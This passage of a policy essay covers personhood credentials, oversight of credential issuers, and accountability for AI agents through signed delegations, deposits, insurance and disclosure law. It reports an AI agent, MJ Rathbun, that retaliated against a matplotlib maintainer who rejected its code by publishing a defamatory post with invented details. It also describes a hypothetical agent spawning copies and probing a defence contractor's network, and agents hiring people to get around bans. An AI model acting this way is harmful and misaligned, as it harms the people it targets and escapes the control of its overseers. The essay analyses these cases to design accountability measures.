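A later government can also use old records for purposes that the people who supplied them never expected. New Design Congress' *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* describes a searchable national citizenship database that US officials unveiled in June 2025. It is now used to check voter rolls, benefit claims and deportation orders. The paper concludes that accountability was always a meaningless safeguard for digital identity, but that goes too far, since courts and voters have stopped or weakened some identity schemes in India, Britain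 and the EU.

### Who could catch an issuer's abuses

No single form of oversight would catch everything that can go wrong.

| Oversight | Most likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Law and courts | Wrongful refusals, and sites that demand too much | Secret abuses, and harm to people in other countries |
| Licensing and audits | Careless enrolment, stolen keys, records kept too long | Fraud that the licensing government itself ordered |
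| A body like ICANN | Unfair removal of an issuer from a shared list | Abuses that need a quick response |
| Competition law | Deals and technical rules that shut out rivals | An honest monopoly, or fraud by a small issuer |
| Public counts of credentials | False credentials or cancellations in large numbers | The removal of one critic |

An issuer may know about weaknesses in its own system and use them to create false credentials. Adler and colleagues also warn that a trustworthy issuer may become less so, for example when its staff change, so one audit at the start isn't enough.

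Auditors can detect large-scale fraud by checking a small random sample. In the earlier example, a government adds five million invented people to 25 million real holders. An auditor who picked 20 enrolment records at random and tried to visit the people named in them would have only a 2.6% chance of finding that all 20 were real. This works only if the issuer keeps names and the government lets the auditor choose the records. The governments most likely to cheat would refuse, but sites could treat a refusal as a reason to reject their credentials.

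Buterin compares inspecting World's Orbs to international inspections of nuclear sites. He also suggests that a phone should be able to prove which manufacturer's Orb enrolled its owner, and ideally which Orb. Sites could then reject credentials from a corrupt manufacturer or Orb. This would also shut out honest people who had enrolled through it, so they would need a quick way to enrol again. Proving a credential's origin also conflicts with issuer blinding, which hides that origin from the site.

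Adler and colleagues suggest ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses, as a model for a global consortium of issuers and governments. ICANN has a council that makes policy, supporting organisations for different interests, a committee of governments, and regular public meetings.

In 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the registry for .org addresses, which many charities use, to a private equity firm. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to withdraw Russia's internet domains, saying its role was to keep the system working for everyone. A similar body could block the sale of an important issuer to an unsuitable owner and resist calls to cut off an entire country. But the same neutrality could make it slow to remove a government that was issuing credentials to people who don't exist.

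Standards bodies also tend to favour organisations that can afford to attend. Blockchain Commons' *Reflections on recent conversations about digital identity* reports experienced practitioners' complaints that a 2025 digital identity conference sidelined talks on decentralised systems, including one held in a small, hot room on the top floor. Its writer admits to hearing mostly from people with strong opinions, so this is weak evidence about standards work in general.

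The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from forcing businesses that depend on them to use the platform's own identification service. An app developer could use this rule if Apple or Google insisted on its own credential. The rule wouldn't help if developers freely chose the same issuer because everyone else had.

Browser makers now expect issuers of website certificates to enter new certificates in public logs that nobody can quietly edit. In 2015, such logs helped to expose certificates for Google's domains that Google had never requested. If sites rejected every proof-of-personhood credential missing from a similar log, the public could count the credentials, and an issuer couldn't create any in secret. World already publishes a list of its holders' keys.

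A national total is a weak check while few people have enrolled, but daily counts for each office would reveal more. An office with five desks that spends 20 minutes on each person can enrol 120 people in an eight-hour day, so a daily count of 5,000 would be a clear warning. A government could still hide its five million false holders by adding 20 a day at each of 1,000 offices for 250 working days. Counts for very small offices could also reveal who had enrolled, so an issuer would have to combine them.

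Public logs and random audits are the best combination against false credentials, because the logs establish how many credentials exist and the audits test whether real people hold them. Neither helps people who have been wrongly refused a credential, so they need a way to appeal.

### Which sites may ask at all

Oversight of issuers doesn't stop sites from demanding credentials they don't need. EFF's *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025) describes efforts to get online companies to adopt identity and age checks with digital IDs in mind. A company that has already paid to connect to a digital ID wallet has little reason to run only the one check the law required.

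A voluntary credential can also become almost compulsory. Suppose a forum has 1,000 human members and 1,000 bots, all unverified. If 800 of the people verify themselves, the human share of unverified accounts falls from half to one in six, even though the number of bots hasn't changed. Readers then have a better reason to hide unverified posts, and the last 200 people have to enrol or lose their audience. Adler and colleagues warn that readers may discount what unverified people write, or even label it disinformation.

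One proposal would make the credential optional for the basic service and use it to unlock extra features. It would also have governments decide where people should be able to present a personhood credential instead of an identity document. That right would be valuable because it would stop a site from demanding a name when it only needs to count people. A dishonest site might still trick users into uploading their passports by claiming that their credentials needed renewing.

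EU law requires the largest platforms to accept the digital identity wallet when a user wants to log in with it, but nobody may lose access to public or private services for not using a wallet. A law on personhood credentials could adopt the same rule and let a service require a credential only if duplicate accounts would harm other people, a simple limit on use wouldn't be enough, and people without a credential have another way to take part. A binding vote could meet these conditions, but a newspaper that only wants to keep out crawlers could not, because it can limit how many pages each visitor loads. DiResta also wants much of the internet to stay open to people who haven't proved anything about themselves.

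American attitudes seem to support such limits. DiResta surveyed the public in November 2025 with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown. More than 75% of respondents said they would use a credential for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would use one for social media. DiResta reported these figures before the survey's release, without the sample size or question wording, so they are only a rough guide.

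People were most willing to use credentials at banks and hospitals, where proof of personhood adds least. These institutions usually need to know their customers' names, so they have little use for a credential that hides them. People were least willing to use credentials on social media, where fake crowds are a serious problem. If they did as they said, a social network that required a credential could lose most of its users.

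*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of research on age checks, cautions that people's stated views of a technology may differ from what they do later. It also reports that about 71% of Americans support age checks on social media. Someone can want a rule that protects children without wanting to prove anything about themselves. DiResta observes that people often adopt digital IDs because life becomes difficult without them. Even if most Americans eventually used personhood credentials on social media, that alone would not mean they had come to approve of them.

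## Holding AI agents to account through the people behind them

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution. The agent then researched Shambaugh online and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included invented details.

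Nobody could find out who ran the agent described in Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. It used OpenClaw, free software that people run on their own computers with commercial or open AI models, so no single company could identify the operator or switch the agent off.

The operator came forward six days later, still anonymously. The operator said that the agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and used models from several providers, so no one company could see everything it did. The operator also described sending it messages of five to ten words and telling it to answer comments without asking, but denied ordering or reading the post. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without being told to, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI.

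While the operator was still unknown, the news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotes that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this a case of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, so they had no public reputation to lose.

### Which software, which person, who is responsible

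People dealing with an agent may want to know which software it is, whether a person stands behind it, and who is accountable for any harm it causes. The answer to one question often doesn't help answer the others.

Everyone in the matplotlib dispute could see that MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent, but they could learn nothing from this about its owner. Identifying the software more precisely would not have helped much. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes giving each agent a fingerprint based on its model and usual behaviour, so that a site notices if someone secretly swaps the model. MJ Rathbun's operator switched models routinely, so the agent's fingerprint would have kept changing even though the same person was responsible for it throughout.

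A personhood credential could show that a real person had authorised an AI agent, and let a site limit how many agents each person runs. Contracts and courts would still decide whether that person has to pay for any damage the agent causes.

The dispute took place on GitHub, a code-hosting platform. GitHub's *Terms of Service* (effective April 2026) let a person run a "machine account" for automated tasks and make its owner responsible for everything it does. Each person may have one free machine account and one free personal account. But a free account requires only a valid email address, and a real name is optional, so GitHub may be unable to find the owner it holds responsible.

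In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin identity" to mean the link between an AI's actions and a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. A personhood credential provides an even thinner link, since it leads to a person without revealing who they are.

### One delegation from start to finish

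Suppose Alice wants an agent to fix bugs in three GitHub projects, and GitHub accepts personhood credentials. Her signed authorisation for the agent, called a delegation, could work as follows.

1. **The key.** The agent's software generates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to Alice's phone.
2. **The limits.** Alice approves a statement that the holder of this key may propose changes and post comments in the three projects until Friday.
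3. **The proof.** Her phone proves in zero knowledge that she holds a valid credential and that N is her pseudonym on GitHub. It includes the text of the delegation in the hash used to make the proof, so nobody can attach the proof to a different text.
4. **The visit.** The agent sends GitHub the delegation and the proof, and signs a random number from GitHub with its private key. GitHub checks that N isn't on its ban list, that N doesn't have too many agents, and that the delegation is still valid and covers what the agent wants to do.
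5. **The consequences.** If the agent misbehaves, GitHub blocks its key. If Alice's agents keep causing trouble, GitHub bans N, which stops all of them and Alice's own account. Alice can also withdraw the delegation herself.

The agent never receives the secret in Alice's credential. A thief who breaks into its server can act in three projects until Friday, but can't open accounts in her name elsewhere.

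This protection causes a problem when an agent finds a useful site that Alice didn't expect, because the agent needs a new pseudonym for that site and only her phone can compute one. If the phone asks for her approval each time, she may be asleep, or may get so used to the requests that she approves them without reading. The agent could show every site the same identifier, but then the sites could match their records. Giving the agent the secret would avoid both problems, but would let it act as Alice anywhere. Asking her is safest for sites that count people, and an ordinary shop usually doesn't need the credential.

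The limits in a delegation also control some kinds of harm better than others. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between limits on resources, such as files or accounts, and instructions in ordinary language. Conventional software can enforce a limit on resources even if someone has tricked the AI, but an instruction depends on the AI interpreting it correctly. MJ Rathbun's instructions included "Don't be an asshole", which did not prevent the post.

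South and colleagues suggest having an AI model translate a person's wishes into strict rules, which the person then checks. This would work well for limiting spending or restricting access to a private folder, but it would do less to prevent defamation, because an agent that is allowed to post comments can post defamatory ones.

### What current standards and tools cover

Many sites have no special way to admit an agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the relevant standards, an agent that uses a current login system without changes usually either reuses its principal's login, so the site can't tell the two apart, or gets a permanent key with far more access than it needs.

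South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, and on OAuth, which lets one service use a person's data on another. Their design has three tokens. One describes the user, one describes the agent, and the third is a user-signed delegation that refers to the other two. A site can check all three with the company that runs the login service.

This would be relatively easy to introduce because many sites already use these standards. But it would also give the login company a record of where each agent goes, as South and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest using different pseudonyms for different sites, or signed credentials that a site can check without asking a central provider. A personhood credential could replace the user token for people who don't want a login company to know what their agents do.

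The IETF, which sets internet standards, is working on a narrower problem. Its *Web Bot Auth* working group is developing a way for crawlers and agents to sign their requests, so that a site can tell which company or product sent them. The group explicitly excludes authenticating the agent's end user, reputation, and methods for detecting bots that don't take part. It planned to submit its main specifications in April 2026, but according to IETF slides, its first meeting revealed no clear view of the scope.

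The exclusion keeps the standard manageable and avoids making everyone who uses an agent identify themselves. Web Bot Auth will help a newspaper recognise a search company's crawler, but it would not have identified MJ Rathbun's operator, who could have signed requests with a newly created key or left them unsigned.

World's AgentKit addresses the question Web Bot Auth leaves out. World launched a test version on 17 March 2026, according to ForkLog (2026). The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes how a verified person can delegate their World ID to an agent. AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Cloudflare and the exchange Coinbase. World has since widened access to AgentKit, as Unchained reports in *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI*.

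To use AgentKit with the browser service Browserbase, a person who has visited an Orb registers a cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain that links wallets to verified people. The agent then signs a message with that wallet for each session, and the same wallet can pay for the session. This is convenient but a privacy risk, because every site that sees the wallet's address can look up its payments and compare records with other sites. To avoid this, the person would have to use a separate wallet for each site.

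| Scheme | What a site learns about the software | What it learns about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which company or product sent the request | Nothing |
| The three tokens of South and colleagues | An identifier for the agent, and any details added to it | An account with a login provider, perhaps under a real name |
| AgentKit | Which wallet the agent uses | That someone verified by an Orb registered the wallet |

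None of these schemes could have forced MJ Rathbun's operator to take part. That would have required GitHub to refuse machine accounts without a delegation.

### The matplotlib case under each issuer

If GitHub had done so, it could have banned the operator's pseudonym, whichever issuer had granted the credential. That would have stopped the agent's code, comments and post, because the agent published all three through GitHub. But the issuer could not have suspended the operator, because it can't identify a holder from a pseudonym.

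A delegation could contain an encrypted enrolment number. Alice's phone would encrypt the number of her enrolment record with a court's public key and prove in zero knowledge that it had used the right number. GitHub would store the result but could not read it. If a judge ordered the number decrypted, the issuer could use it to look up Alice's record.

| Issuer | Could it suspend the operator? | Could it name the operator to a court? | Who might press it to name someone wrongly? | How could the operator return? |
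|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Yes | Yes, from its register | Its own ministers or police | With a second nationality |
| Biometric company | Yes | Not from the body scan, but perhaps from other records | Governments where it operates | By deleting the scan data and enrolling again |
| Platform | Yes | Only if it has a name or payment details | Governments where it operates | With a new account, often for cents |
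| Device maker | Yes, by rejecting the phone | Often, from purchase or account records | Governments where it sells phones | With another phone |
| Vouching network | Yes, if its members or jurors agree | Yes, if its list contains names | Members with a grudge | With new people to vouch |
| Regular meetings | Only until the next meeting | No | Nobody, since it has no names | By attending the next meeting |

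**Governments** can best help a victim go to court, because the enrolment record leads to a legal name and usually an address. That access also makes them the most dangerous issuers. A ministry that wants to unmask someone whose agent translates criticism of it might call the criticism defamation. It could also name an innocent person, since outsiders can't check which citizen belongs to an enrolment number. If the operator lived abroad, Shambaugh would need help from a foreign government and its courts.

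**World** could cancel the operator's credential but has no name to give a court. It might still be able to help identify the operator, because the Bavarian regulator found that it receives users' network addresses. An operator who used AgentKit, World's agent tool, could be easier to trace than one who used only the plain credential, because a court could also follow the wallet's payments to an exchange that knows who the customer is.

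**Platforms** can act fastest. GitHub can close an account without a court's permission, and it can see everything the agent has done there. But if it relied on email addresses, the operator could open a new account within minutes. If a **device maker** issued the credential, returning could cost the operator as much as a used phone, though the agent ran on a virtual machine and would have had to be verified through the operator's phone.

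In **vouching networks**, the people who vouched for an operator might know them personally and may be able to persuade them to switch an agent off. But members may also turn against an operator before the facts are clear. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, saying a witch hunt would not be productive. **Regular meetings** protect the operator's identity best and impose the weakest lasting penalty, because each month's token produces a new pseudonym.

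A banned operator could return with a credential from another issuer that GitHub accepted. The operator could also rent a stranger's credential, perhaps for around $13. A court that unsealed the number would then identify the stranger instead of the operator.

Even so, limits per person would make larger attacks harder. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. Under GitHub's limit of one free machine account per person, that person would need to rent about a hundred credentials for roughly $1,300 and trust a hundred strangers to keep quiet.

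### Why a victim may need a name

A credential that hides its holder's identity lets a site ban that person and limit how many agents they run. But a victim can't collect damages from someone known only by a pseudonym, and a court can't order that person to do anything.

Some remedies don't require the operator's name. Shambaugh invited the operator to make contact anonymously, asked which model and instructions the agent used, and later asked the operator to shut it down. The operator published the instructions, and the agent stopped posting on GitHub. To rule out impostors, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to be the operator to post a code from one of the agent's accounts. With a delegation, the operator could have proved they ran the agent by signing a message under the pseudonym, and GitHub could have delivered Shambaugh's questions directly to them.

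This depended on the operator's willingness to answer. Someone who had lost a job because of an agent's false claims might want compensation, but an operator who intended the harm would have good reason to stay silent.

American courts already let a victim sue an unnamed person and ask a judge to make the platform hand over its records. Before agreeing, many courts require evidence that the claim has merit and an attempt to notify the anonymous person. These safeguards are useful because some people sue only to find out who a critic is. But the records may contain only a disposable email address and the network address of a rented server.

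A sealed enrolment number would be better for the judge to open. To prevent one official from opening it secretly, three independent bodies could each hold part of the key, with any two needed to use it. They could also publish how many seals they opened each year.

But a seal gives up unlinkability, because two of the three bodies could together trace a delegation to its principal, and a government might have power over all three. The seal should therefore be part of the delegation to an agent, never part of the credential that Alice uses for herself. Sites should require it only where an agent can do serious damage, such as by moving other people's money or publishing to a large audience.

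An operator could avoid the seal by opening an ordinary account and letting an undisclosed agent use it, since a personhood credential doesn't show who is using the account. GitHub could then ban the pseudonym, but there would be no seal for a court to open.

### Deposits and insurance

A deposit could compensate a victim without identifying anyone. Ramil and colleagues propose that owners pledge collateral before their agents act. If an arbitrator upheld a complaint, the victim would receive some or all of the money, and the owner would have to pay again before sending another agent.

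A deposit would give careless operators a reason to supervise their agents. MJ Rathbun's operator could lose it without anyone having to prove who had decided to write the post. But to deter a deliberate attack, the deposit has to exceed the attacker's gain divided by the chance of losing the deposit. If an attack is worth $1,000 to the operator and one complaint in four succeeds, the deposit must be more than $4,000. At 4% interest, tying up that sum costs an honest operator $160 a year, and many people don't have $4,000 to set aside.

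One of Shambaugh's readers suggested charging AI agents the equivalent of $100 for each code submission. Another wondered whether an agent might extort the money from someone. Paying victims out of deposits would also encourage false complaints, so somebody would have to investigate each one.

Insurance would spread the cost. Alice could give an insurer her name and get a certificate. Her phone could then use the certificate to prove to GitHub that her agent is insured, without revealing who she is. If one agent in 10,000 caused $50,000 of harm each year, the average cost would be $5 per agent, before the insurer's expenses. The insurer could charge more to people who let their agents act without supervision, or refuse to cover them.

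Car insurance is an encouraging precedent. Drivers in the EU must have liability cover, and each country has a body that compensates people injured by drivers nobody can trace. A similar fund for agents could pay victims whose attacker had no insurance. But insurers have long records of car accidents and almost none of harm by AI agents, so their first prices would be guesses. Alice would also have more privacy than if every site had her name, but her insurer would still hold a list of names that a government could demand.

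### Legal entities that AIs run and people own

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name.

Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate. Its owners would give it to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. A victim could therefore trace the action to the A-corp and its owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

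The proposal is also meant to influence the AI systems themselves. Arbel and colleagues argue that holding humans liable won't be enough when agents make many decisions that no human reviews. An A-corp that had to pay damages would have less money and computing power for its goals, so its AI manager would have a reason to avoid causing harm and to give power only to AIs with the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of resources, leaving stable entities that respond to the law. They call this stable identity of the AI itself "thick identity".

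This second part is speculative because it depends on AI systems protecting an A-corp's resources over long periods, and no A-corp yet exists to test whether they would. Selection by bankruptcy would also come too late for people harmed by the A-corps that failed.

The first part is more practical, but it has the same weakness as limited companies. If an A-corp holds $50, its victims can recover at most $50 from it, so the law would need to require minimum capital or insurance. Arbel and colleagues also conclude that voluntary registration won't be enough. Someone experimenting with an agent at home is unlikely to set up a company for it first.

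An A-corp would have little use for a personhood credential, because its registry would record the owners' names and could limit how many A-corps each of them owned. A-corps are therefore more suitable for agents that trade or sign contracts than for those that post on forums for people who need to stay anonymous.

### Agents that belong to companies

A company has no body to scan and no nationality, so it can't hold a personhood credential. If a site demanded one, the company might use an employee's. The site could then ban that employee for the conduct of software they didn't choose and couldn't switch off.

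It makes more sense for a company's agents to sign requests in the company's name, as Web Bot Auth is designed to allow. The company has an address and assets, and courts are used to holding companies responsible. When a customer sued Air Canada over incorrect information from its chatbot, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

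South and colleagues relate such cases to the law of agency, under which a principal can be bound by what an agent reasonably appears to have permission to do, though they note that it is unclear how courts will apply this to AI. With a signed delegation, a customer could check whether an agent may offer a refund, and the company could show that it had never allowed the agent to sell its aircraft. A uniform law adopted by 49 US states may also let customers undo a mistake they made when dealing with an automated system if the system gave them no way to correct it.

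Sites that count people should not count companies. Otherwise one person could register a hundred companies and get a hundred extra votes. A shop can let agents acting for companies browse and buy, but a petition site should not let them sign.

### Agents that pass on work or hire people

Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's AI and sends out cheaper agents to test nearby networks. One of these networks belongs to a defence contractor. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and no company admits to running the one that approved the connection.

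Tracing such a case requires a chain of delegations, each signed by the agent that passed the work on. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would require sites to check the whole chain and prevent agents from granting more permission than they have. It also recommends time limits on each delegation. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely used token format could carry such a chain in a form sites could verify, and that this was holding back adoption by businesses.

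Checking each delegation separately isn't enough, because permissions can add up to more than the person granted. Suppose Alice lets her travel agent spend $500, and it lets ten other agents spend $200 each. Each agent's limit is below $500, but together the ten can spend $2,000. To prevent this, a payment service would have to subtract every purchase from Alice's original $500. Sites that limit the number of agents per person should likewise count all ten towards Alice's limit, or she could evade it by letting one agent create the rest.

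The chain is easiest to enforce within a single company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation can control all of its own agents, and several can agree on rules for a shared marketplace, but no central authority governs agents on the open internet, where MJ Rathbun operated. An agent there can omit the earlier links in its chain and present itself as the start of a new one, unless the site requires every chain to begin with a credential.

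An agent can also break the link to its principal by hiring someone. If a site refuses the agent, the agent can pay a person on a marketplace such as RentAHuman to open an account and post its text. The site receives a valid credential from a real person, and any ban falls on that worker. Marketplaces could reduce this problem by requiring a delegation from every agent that offers a job and keeping it with the payment record. A court could then identify the principal, and the worker could show who had given the instructions. Agents would still be able to hire people through private messages, where no marketplace would check for a delegation.

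### Sorting by behaviour

Cloudflare argues that sites should pay less attention to whether a visitor is human and more to what the visitor does, because some bots are useful and some people are abusive. The distinction between bots and people is also getting less clear as people ask agents to shop and read for them. A shop that wants to stop someone from reserving every concert ticket can limit reservations for everyone, without finding out who is using an AI.

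This is a sound approach to excessive traffic, and it doesn't exclude people without credentials. It would have worked less well for matplotlib, because the agent published the attack eight hours after starting, when its activity could still have passed for a long working day. Until then it had submitted a plausible code change and given little sign of what would follow. Shambaugh later found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break, which no human would do.

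The project also had a good reason to care who did the work. Shambaugh had set the task aside for new contributors and spent more time describing it than it would have taken to write the code. The task was meant to teach someone, so having even a perfectly behaved agent do it would have defeated the purpose. Votes and petitions are reserved for people too. Although behaviour is the better test for deciding how much a visitor may use a site, a personhood credential is better for anything the site has reserved for people.

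### What disclosure laws can achieve

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. An organisation that publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

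The disclosure rules also cover open-source systems, but the Act's duties for AI users don't apply to people who use it for purely personal, non-professional reasons. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described the project as a social experiment, might be exempt from those duties. California's narrower law prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

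Disclosure helps people decide how much to trust a message, and it gives honest companies a common rule. But MJ Rathbun was openly an AI agent, and that didn't stop the attack or lead anyone to the agent's operator. Shambaugh found that about a quarter of the online comments on the dispute took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to the agent's post.

Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the label or tell the agent to claim to be human. A regulator would then have to discover the deception and find the operator before it could impose a fine. A personhood credential doesn't expose the lie either, because the operator is a real person and can lend the agent their account.

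Sites therefore need to avoid making it harder to declare an agent than to hide one. If a declared agent needs a deposit, insurance and a sealed identity, while an undeclared one can use its owner's account for free, many operators will not declare their agents. GitHub could instead give declared agents higher limits and a direct connection to its services, apply the strictest conditions only to dangerous permissions, and ban the owner's pseudonym when it catches an agent posing as a person.
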